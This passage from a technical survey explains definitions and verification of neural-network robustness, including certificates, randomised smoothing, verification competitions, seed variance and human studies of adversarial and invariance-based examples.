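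In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) concluded that the 2024 definition could be too strict. In their example, a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The 2024 definition counts this as a violation at a threshold of 80%, but an operator who discards every answer below 80% would never act on "cat". Their symmetric version therefore requires two nearby inputs to have the same label only if the network's confidence is above the threshold for both.

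Replacing every low-confidence label with the abstention symbol ⊥ turns the symmetric version into exactly the definition from Leino and colleagues. For the two-reading classifier with ε = 0.1, the symmetric version holds at thresholds of 0.537 and above (a score of 0.15), while the 2024 version holds only at 0.574 and above (a score of 0.3).

The symmetric version is sometimes easier to prove. One test network recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor inputs and has 500 neurons. For input changes of up to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the 2026 tool proved the symmetric property in about 11 seconds but reached no answer on the 2024 property in two hours. At a threshold of 0.6, the tool showed that the network fails even the symmetric version by finding two nearby inputs with different labels and confidence above 60% at both.

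Both versions are only as meaningful as the confidence itself. Multiplying the two-reading classifier's scores by ten would change none of its labels but would raise the lowest thresholds from 0.537 to 0.818 and from 0.574 to 0.953, so a guarantee at 80% would be lost. With the original scores, confidence never exceeds 0.832 for readings between 0 and 1, so a guarantee at 85% would hold but would cover no inputs. A threshold of 80% is useful only if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and neither definition requires this.

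### Every perturbation or most of them

Under all of the definitions above, a single bad perturbation makes a classifier fail. Probabilistic robustness is instead the probability that the label stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) gave an early version in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They argued that when a network can violate a property, estimating how often it does so is more informative than reporting only that verification failed.

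If the true label is class 1 everywhere within an L∞ radius of 0.2 around (0.6, 0.5), the two-reading classifier has adversarial examples there, such as (0.4, 0.5), where the score is −0.1. If each reading varies independently, with every value within 0.2 of its original equally likely, the possible inputs form a square of side 0.4 and area 0.16. The classifier outputs class 0 in a triangle with corners (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.55, 0.7), which has an area of ½ × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.0225. Adversarial examples therefore make up 0.0225 / 0.16, or about 14.1%, of the possible inputs, and the classifier outputs the correct label for the other 85.9%.

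To judge from this probability whether a decision is robust, someone has to set a tolerance, the largest share of perturbations that may change the label. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) requires robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". The decision at (0.6, 0.5) is robust with a tolerance of 15% but not with a tolerance of 10%.

Robustness has more than one definition, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) shows. The calculation above concerns a single input. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) defines a global version, which draws random pairs of close inputs from the distribution that real inputs follow and requires the probability that a pair violates robustness to stay below a set limit. A classifier with decision boundaries can still meet this definition, as long as few of these pairs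 straddle one.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of training methods for probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 trained models, 7 image data sets, 10 network designs and 13 training methods. The researchers tested each model on unaltered images, under four kinds of attack, and under random noise of several sizes and distributions.

Adversarial training methods use an attack to search for the worst perturbation of each training image, then train the network on the altered image. Another family of methods adds random noise to the training images. The results below are for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack is AutoAttack, the strongest of the four, and the noise is uniform.

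| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Labels that survive noise of radius 0.03 | Labels that survive noise of radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD method) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

After ordinary training, 97.64% of labels stay the same under small random noise, but the attack succeeds on every image. Training with random noise raises that percentage, but the attack still succeeds every time. Adversarial training improves robustness to both the noise and the attack. In most cases it also gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose, and Zhang and colleagues describe this improvement as coming "for free". They tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

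Adversarial training does not provide robustness to small noise "for free", because the adversarially trained network labels fewer images correctly even without noise. The two noise columns leave out this difference, since they count only images that the network labelled correctly to begin with. Multiplying accuracy by survival gives the share of all images labelled correctly both before and after the noise. By this measure, ordinary training does better at a radius of 0.03 (92.6% against 83.5% for adversarial training) but much worse at 0.12 (44.6% against 79.5%). Adversarial training also took about ten times as long, and its probabilistic robustness fell further between training and test images.

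Supporters of the probabilistic definition argue that engineers manage risk and do not expect to eliminate it. *PRoA* (2022) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, for the point that some risk remains after protective measures are taken. Robey and colleagues add that training against the worst case can be "overly conservative". In the table, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 11 points, which supports their argument, at least where inputs are altered by rain or sensor noise rather than by an attacker.

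The argument fails when there is an attacker, because attackers do not pick perturbations at random. Casadio and colleagues found that random sampling gave their networks scores of 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness. They called such scores deceptive. Their verifier had found that almost none of the test images were robust after ordinary training. The ordinary network in the table is an even clearer example. Zhang and colleagues largely accept the point and present probabilistic robustness as a complement to worst-case robustness.

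The result also depends on the choice of noise distribution. At a radius of 0.1, 61.65% of the ordinary network's labels stay the same under uniform noise, but only 44.2% do under Gaussian noise. The adversarially trained network is less sensitive to the choice, with 96.59% unchanged under uniform noise and 94.5% under Gaussian noise.

In the two-reading classifier, the result depends on how the two sensors' errors are related, even when the radius stays at 0.2 and each reading on its own remains uniformly distributed. If both sensors err by the same amount in the same direction, the score never falls below 0.1 and the label survives every perturbation. If they err by the same amount in opposite directions, the label survives only 75% of perturbations. The 85.9% figure applies only to independent errors, and an engineer would have to study the real sensors to know which figure to use.

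Estimating the probability also takes work, particularly when failures are rare. Webb and colleagues adapted a method for estimating the probability of rare events, but when the method finds no violation, the result is only a statistical estimate that none exists. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu, 2025) finds that existing assessments have to trade precision against computation, and proposes tower robustness, a measure based on hypothesis testing.

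Even a high survival rate can allow many failures. The adversarially trained network's rate of 99.63% at a radius of 0.03 means that about one perturbation in 270 changes a correct label. If a car's camera took 30 pictures a second, each with fresh noise, that would be one wrong label every nine seconds on average. Whether the car could tolerate this would depend on how its other systems handled a single wrong label.

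## How invariance is checked and what the results show

Researchers usually can't compute the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, so they bound it. Proving that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.1, and finding a differently labelled input at a distance of 0.2 gives an upper bound of 0.2.

Over a whole test set, true robust accuracy lies between certified robust accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified robust accuracy counts only the images that the classifier labels correctly and for which local robustness has been proved, while accuracy under attack counts every image for which the attack failed.

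### Bounding and splitting

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves that a decision is locally robust or produces a counterexample. The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, a method that Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The method works on networks whose neurons compute a ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

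1. The verifier replaces each ReLU with straight-line limits and computes a value that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the neighbourhood. If this value is positive, the label cannot change.
2. If the value is negative, the verifier picks one neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is not. Within each case that ReLU is a straight line, so the limits become tighter.
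3. It repeats both steps on each case until every case has a positive value or a counterexample turns up.

Suppose a tiny network decides whether two sensors agree. It computes the score 0.25 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and outputs "agree" if the score is positive. Within an L∞ distance of 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5), the readings differ by at most 0.2, so each ReLU returns at most 0.2. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately gets a lower bound of 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15, which is too low to prove that the label is always "agree". But at least one ReLU always returns zero, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If the verifier splits the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, it gets a lower bound of 0.05 in each, which proves that the label is "agree" throughout the neighbourhood.

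Thirty neurons that all need splitting could produce 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Brau and colleagues recount that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The result concerns the worst case, and practical verifiers avoid most of the splits. Ren and colleagues noticed that the computed value nearly always rises with each split, so a verifier can make several splits at once and backtrack if it goes too far. On 500 problems with handwritten digits and small photographs, this cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

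A complete verifier gives an exact answer at the chosen radius if it finishes. If it runs out of time, researchers count the image as not proved, so certified robust accuracy is only a lower bound.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A cheaper method uses a network's Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how fast its list of scores can change as the input moves. In the L2 norm, the gap between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast, because one score may fall while the other rises. The label therefore cannot change within the distance

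C = margin / (L√2).

Suppose the two-reading classifier gives class 1 the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 and class 0 the score 0. At (0.6, 0.5) the margin is 0.3 and L is √5, so C = 0.3 / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.095. The true distance to the boundary is 0.134. The certificate is correct but 29% too small, because the formula allows for the class 0 score to rise, while here it is always 0.

Rewriting the scores as s/2 and −s/2 leaves every label and every margin unchanged. L falls to √2.5, and the certificate becomes 0.3 / √5 ≈ 0.134, which is exact. So the size of a certificate can depend on how the designer writes the scores as well as on where the boundary lies.

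Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but in ordinary deep networks the product is usually so large that the certificates are too small to be useful. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore restrict each layer's constant to at most 1, for example by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also have to train for large margins, because small margins give small certificates even when L is small.

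Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but changing the image by an L2 distance of about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and no search.

The method doesn't suit standard transformers, the dominant architecture for language models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

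A mistake in L can also make a certificate false. One common algorithm approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too small and a radius that is too large. In the rewritten two-reading classifier, an estimate of L that is 11% too low would raise the certificate from 0.134 to 0.15, beyond the true boundary. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code for the abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance existed for more images than it had left uncertified.

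### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its design. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and outputs the label with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting procedure rather than to the original network. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels, the certified L2 radius is

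(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

With σ = 0.1, the classifier assigns class 1 to about 91% of the noisy copies of (0.6, 0.5). Ψ⁻¹(0.91) is 1.34 and Ψ⁻¹(0.09) is −1.34, so smoothing gives a radius of 0.134. This is the exact distance to the decision boundary because the classifier is linear.

In practice p_A is unknown, so one estimates it by counting votes. If 910 of 1,000 copies vote for class 1, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.878, and therefore that the radius is at least about 0.12. Raising this bound closer to 0.134 takes more copies, and each copy requires another run of the network.

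A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, whereas probabilistic robustness tolerates some that change the prediction. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample of votes made the radius too large.

### Attacks as upper bounds

A successful attack proves that the boundary is no farther from the original input than the altered input is. The two-reading classifier outputs class 0 at (0.48, 0.62), which is an L2 distance of 0.17 from (0.6, 0.5). The first Lipschitz certificate gives a lower bound of 0.095, so the distance to the boundary is between 0.095 and 0.17.

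How close an upper bound is to the true distance depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues ran two attacks and their own search tool, DLV, on the same 500 handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method, which shifts all pixels at once, fooled the network on 97.2% of the images at its largest setting, with an average L2 change of 0.32. DLV reached 98% with an average of 0.27. A slower attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, reached 99% with an average of 0.11. Using the fast method alone would have overestimated the typical distance to the boundary about threefold.

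Researchers showed that many published defences withstood the known attacks, but stronger or better-tuned attacks later broke them.

### The first experiments with DLV

Huang and colleagues also used DLV to first test their definition of safety, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The competing method from Katz and colleagues had handled networks with 300 ReLU neurons, while the digit network in the DLV experiments had 630,016. DLV could handle a network of that size because it searched only part of the region.

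For the digits, DLV changed selected activations among the 21,632 in the first hidden layer. For most images, it found a change to at most 100 activations that altered the label, usually within minutes. When limited to 40 activations, DLV could search all the way to the output layer and reported the network safe. This result covers only changes to the 40 chosen activations, with the other 21,592 held fixed.

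In a test on German traffic signs, the network recognised a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0. After about 20 minutes, a search found an altered version that the network classified as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. For a speed limit of 80, the search found an altered version within seconds that the network classified as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.99.

The largest network, VGG16, had 138 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV changed the label of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 0.2% of the activations in the second layer. This is firm evidence of instability in that layer. For another street sign, DLV found no label change when it searched 20,000 selected activations, but these were only about 0.6% of the layer, and the rest were untested.

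### Verifiers in 2026

Verification tools now compete every year on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong one. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

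Thirteen tools competed, up from the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, won, as it had every year since 2021. It scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

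Small networks are no longer hard to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. In the original work, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Image networks are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of 200 problems from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by proving 127 properties and finding 33 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, also found 33 counterexamples but proved no properties. The developers of α,β-CROWN had proposed this set of problems and removed those that a simple bounding method could solve. On 60 problems from networks trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN solved 63.3%.

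These percentages measure the tools' performance rather than the networks' robust accuracy, because finding a counterexample also counts as a success and the problems in these two sets were selected by difficulty. The networks are also modest. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers and correctly label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

The 2026 competition changed the rules for counterexamples that depend on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two programs can compute slightly different scores for the same input. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample even if it broke the property only within a small tolerance. As a result, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

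Under the new rule, the altered input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If the reference software confirms that the output breaks the property, the counterexample is correct and overrides any proof reported by another tool. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against other tools. In the two-reading classifier, an altered input with a score of 0.00005 would belong to this second group, because its label is still class 1.

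Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that computes the reference output. They also want tools to eventually supply proofs that others can check. At present, the organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network, but they mostly have to trust a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it.

### Robust accuracy at a stated radius

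The 60 problems come from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained and describes as state of the art in certified robustness. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All radii in the table are in the L∞ norm, and 8/255 means each colour value may change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last column adds the unresolved images to the proved ones, which gives the highest possible value of the true robust accuracy.

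| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy | Unresolved | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
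| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may still be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many images unresolved for it. The low certified accuracies at 8/255 reflect the networks themselves, because so few images were left unresolved that a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 points.

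Certified robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The networks certified for 8/255 mislabel more than four in ten of these images, while the ordinarily trained network in the tests by Zhang and colleagues mislabelled about one in twenty.

Accuracy under attack can be much higher. According to Brau and colleagues, the best attack-tested network for CIFAR-10 reaches 74%, after training on 300 million artificially generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it, expect such networks to level off at about 90% and estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The existing network took somewhat more than 10²¹. Brau and colleagues give no norm or radius for the 74%, so it can't be compared directly with any row of the table. The 74% is also an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

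More data helps certified networks too. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take about sixteen times as many images.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained in the same way can have very different certified robustness figures because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Le and Cao (2026) measured its effect in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

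Le and Cao trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% accuracy on digits or 84% on frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network at several L∞ radii, with a limit of five minutes per image.

The digit networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points. For the frost networks, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

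Le and Cao compared this spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points. They conclude that many of the reported improvements are unconvincing, since a lucky seed could produce a gain of that size.

Le and Cao's evidence supports the call for confidence intervals better than it supports doubt about the 11 papers. They used ordinary training, while the papers they surveyed concern methods designed to improve certified robustness, which may well vary less from run to run. The spread is also largest near the radius where the average network passes half the images. It was smaller, at 22.3 points, at a radius of 0.006, where the average was 81.6%. Some of the variation may also come from how easy each network is to verify, because an image on which the verifier ran out of time counts the same as one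 with a counterexample.

Le and Cao object that training ten networks and keeping the best amounts to tuning the seed on the test images. They split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.966, but for frost it fell as low as 0.311. The chosen network's individual certificates remain valid, but its average on the images used to choose it is likely to be too favourable. A fresh set of images would give a fairer estimate.

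### What a reported figure covers

A certified robust accuracy of 66.04% at an L∞ radius of 2/255 applies only to the exact network and images tested. If a developer retrains the network or rounds its weights to fit a smaller chip, the changed network is a different function and needs new proofs. For new images from the same source, the figure is an estimate, with a sampling error of about one percentage point if 10,000 images were tested and about ten if 100 were tested. For images from another camera, it may be a poor estimate.

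A radius certified in one norm can also guarantee only a much smaller radius in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by the same amount t has an L2 size of √3072 × t, or about 55t. With colour values between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz-bounded network's L2 certificate of 0.24 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 0.0043, roughly one brightness step. The L2 certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, which an L∞ certificate of one step would not.

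For a single decision, the operator has a certificate only for the input that arrived, which an attacker may already have altered, as Cullen and colleagues warned. Suppose an attacker changes the readings (0.6, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is −0.2. The operator gets class 0 with a valid L2 certificate of 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.089. The certificate guarantees the same label for any original input within 0.089, but the attacker moved the input by 0.22. A certificate rules out tampering with the label only if its radius is at least as large as the biggest change an attacker can make.

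In a real product, the network is usually only one step in a longer process. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies one such process, used to detect faults on satellites. The system monitors reaction wheels, spinning discs that turn a satellite, by recording their speed and friction over time. Ordinary software condenses each recording into two histograms, and two networks with ten hidden neurons each use them to detect two types of fault and rate their urgency.

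The networks are small enough for Marabou, a complete verifier, to analyze fully, but the software that produces the histograms is too complex for it. Longuet and colleagues therefore altered each recording ten times, for example with random noise or a slow drift, and noted the lowest and highest value of each histogram bar. Marabou then checked whether the network gives the same label to every histogram within these limits.

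The proof about the network is exact, but the limits on the histograms are estimates. Some altered recordings may produce histograms outside the limits, and a counterexample within the limits may be a histogram that no real recording could produce. Using 100 alterations instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2%, which suggests that ten capture most of the variation but doesn't prove it.

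Scaling a recording by more than 2% often made a network lose local robustness, while removing up to half of the measurements made little difference for most classes. Many of the failures concerned only the urgency of a fault, so the network was robust in more cases when Longuet and colleagues counted only whether it detected a fault. An engineer might accept a wrong urgency level more readily than a missed fault, but a single rate of local robustness doesn't distinguish between them.

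For one of the two networks, they also proved results that don't depend on sampled alterations. They described a class's typical histograms by setting limits on each bar and on a weighted sum of the bars. They then used Marabou to prove that the network gives that class's label to every histogram within those limits. This worked for "no fault" and for the lowest and highest urgency levels, but they found no suitable limits for the middle level or for any class of the other network.

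## When a small change ought to change the label

A robustness certificate shows that a classifier's label stays the same throughout a neighbourhood. It takes four claims together to show that the classifier is right about every altered version of the input that matters:

1. The classifier labels the original input correctly.
2. It gives every input in the neighbourhood the same label as the original.
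3. Every input in the neighbourhood has the same true label as the original.
4. The neighbourhood contains every altered version that matters in use.

A labelled test set gives evidence for claim 1, and a verifier can prove claim 2. Claim 3 is the assumption Huang and colleagues make about human observers. *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (2024) calls it the label invariance assumption. Claim 4 could be called coverage. Shrinking the neighbourhood makes label invariance more plausible but coverage less plausible.

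For the same decision, an L∞ radius can include inputs with a different true label and still miss an error that sensor drift would cause. Suppose again that the true label is class 1 exactly when x₁ is above 0.55. The two-reading classifier keeps its label for all L∞ changes up to 0.09 around (0.6, 0.5), but some of these inputs truly belong to class 0. A radius of 0.04 keeps the true label constant but still excludes (0.6, 0.9), which truly belongs to class 1 but has a score of −0.1 and gets the label class 0. The classifier will make this error if the second sensor drifts upwards in warm weather, and no radius small enough to keep the true label constant would reveal it.

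### Changes that the classifier ignores

An invariance-based adversarial example changes an image's true label but not the classifier's label, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using a network that can run backwards, from its final list of numbers to an image. A thousand of those numbers are the scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and the rest don't affect the label. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first.

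The network was about as accurate as standard ones, and a gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network. The researchers attribute this effect to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to pick the label but not for using all of it.

These images could differ from the original by any amount, so they do not test whether the label stays the same within a small neighbourhood. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), by much the same group, adds a size limit. It describes a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The classifier is robust to L∞ changes of nearly 0.5, because most pixels start close to black or white. But if a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 turns a 1 into a 4, the rounding removes the stroke and the classifier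 still outputs "1".

### The experiments with handwritten digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this study. They used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image set on which networks had become robust at large radii. Their program starts from a test image, such as an 8. It rotates, shifts, slants and resizes training images of other digits until one nearly matches the 8, then changes the 8 towards that digit in one of two ways:

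- Under L0, which counts the changed pixels, it copies only the groups of pixels that seem to make the difference. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
- Under L∞, it moves each pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The program made 100 images for each setting. One of the researchers also altered images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

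People were almost unanimous about the unaltered digits. The reported success rate was 55% for L0, 21% for L∞ at 0.3 and 37% for L∞ at 0.4. Alterations by hand succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% of the time at 0.4. Some of these rates may be slightly too high. For L0, the paper lists 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 instead of 100. Under the 70% rule, the 2019 version has 48 instead of 55 for L0, and 14 instead of 21 for L∞ at 0.3. The larger figures probably include every image for which the most common answer changed.

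Tramèr and colleagues then ran six networks on the successful images. The table shows how often each network agreed with the new human label.

| Network | L0, about 26 pixels | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Designed for L0 robustness | 38% | 19% | 27% |
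| Analysis by Synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Analysis by Synthesis, pixels rounded | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network agrees with people most often in every column, but the size of its lead depends on which ordinary network is used. The one in the 2019 version agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images, no better than some of the robust networks. The L∞ column at 0.3 is also based on only about 21 images. Tramèr and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment that varied only the training radius. They trained networks of one design for L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, and the networks trained for larger radii agreed with people less often. A network trained for a radius of 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one even on alterations of 0.3 and above.

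They also tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4, meaning that for 87% of test images its label is correct and provably stays the same under any change within that radius. On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, people relabelled 88%, and the network agreed with them 12% of the time. If the proofs also cover 87% of those 50 images, then for at least 75% of them people rejected a label that was provably fixed. The proofs are sound, but label invariance is false at this radius. The error-region definition, which uses the true label of the altered image, would count all these cases as errors.

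A radius of 0.4 is unusually large. At 0.5, the neighbourhood of every image would contain the same uniform grey image, so no classifier could be robust on images of two different digits.

### How a network learns to ignore what matters

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how a network this stable can also score well on test images. The first feature of each input is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second feature is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large, but it nearly always matches the label in the collected data, from which someone has removed the unusual cases. Many other features are each weakly related to the label.

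A classifier trained only for accuracy also uses the weak features, and tiny changes to all of them at once can flip its label. Suppose a developer instead trains for robustness at an L∞ radius of 0.99. At that radius, an attacker can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second, so a classifier that uses only the second is robust. If the second feature matches the label in 99% of the collected data, the robust accuracy is 99%. Yet for every input, a change of just over ½ flips the true label without changing the classifier's label.

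Tramèr and colleagues call the second feature overly robust. Their real example from MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains so under L∞ changes of 0.4. It would be a poor sign in handwriting generally, since anyone can write a thick 1. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though networks trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

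More recent attacks again allow changes beyond a small radius. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes searches for large changes that preserve a network's original label. Changes found for one network work on other networks much less often than ordinary adversarial changes do.

### What people see at the usual radius

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the smaller L∞ radius in the digit experiments. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether people's labels stay the same at this radius. Their best network withstood attack on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629.

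The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the 90% at which the same researchers expect robust networks to level off.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those (about 280 images, just under 3% of the test set), the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had arguably changed the picture's true class. The other invalid images had become ambiguous. Without the 727, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49%.

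These figures are weak evidence because they come from only three labellers, all from the research team. The study also started from images on which the network had changed its label, so it could not find invariance-based examples, where the network's label stays the same. Nobody relabelled the neighbourhoods of the other 7,371 images, and label invariance may fail in some of those too.

There is little later evidence at this radius. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. The audience mostly chose the same labels as the network, "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of the sea. According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected more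 than 80% of perturbations of size 8/255, but a person can notice a change and still give the picture its original label.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used larger photographs to compare changes designed on ordinary networks with changes designed on adversarially trained ones. Online workers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed on ordinary networks had almost no effect on their answers. About 90% of answers no longer named the original animal when the pictures had changes of L2 size 30 designed on an adversarially trained network. A change of that size, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 20 brightness steps. Random changes of the same size do not mislead people. The researchers could also steer people to a chosen wrong animal 60% of the time, compared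 with 11% by chance.

Whether label invariance appears to hold at a given radius depends on how thoroughly someone searches for exceptions, and robust networks are good tools for finding them. As networks improve, a growing share of the remaining attacks counted as successful may involve images whose correct label has changed.

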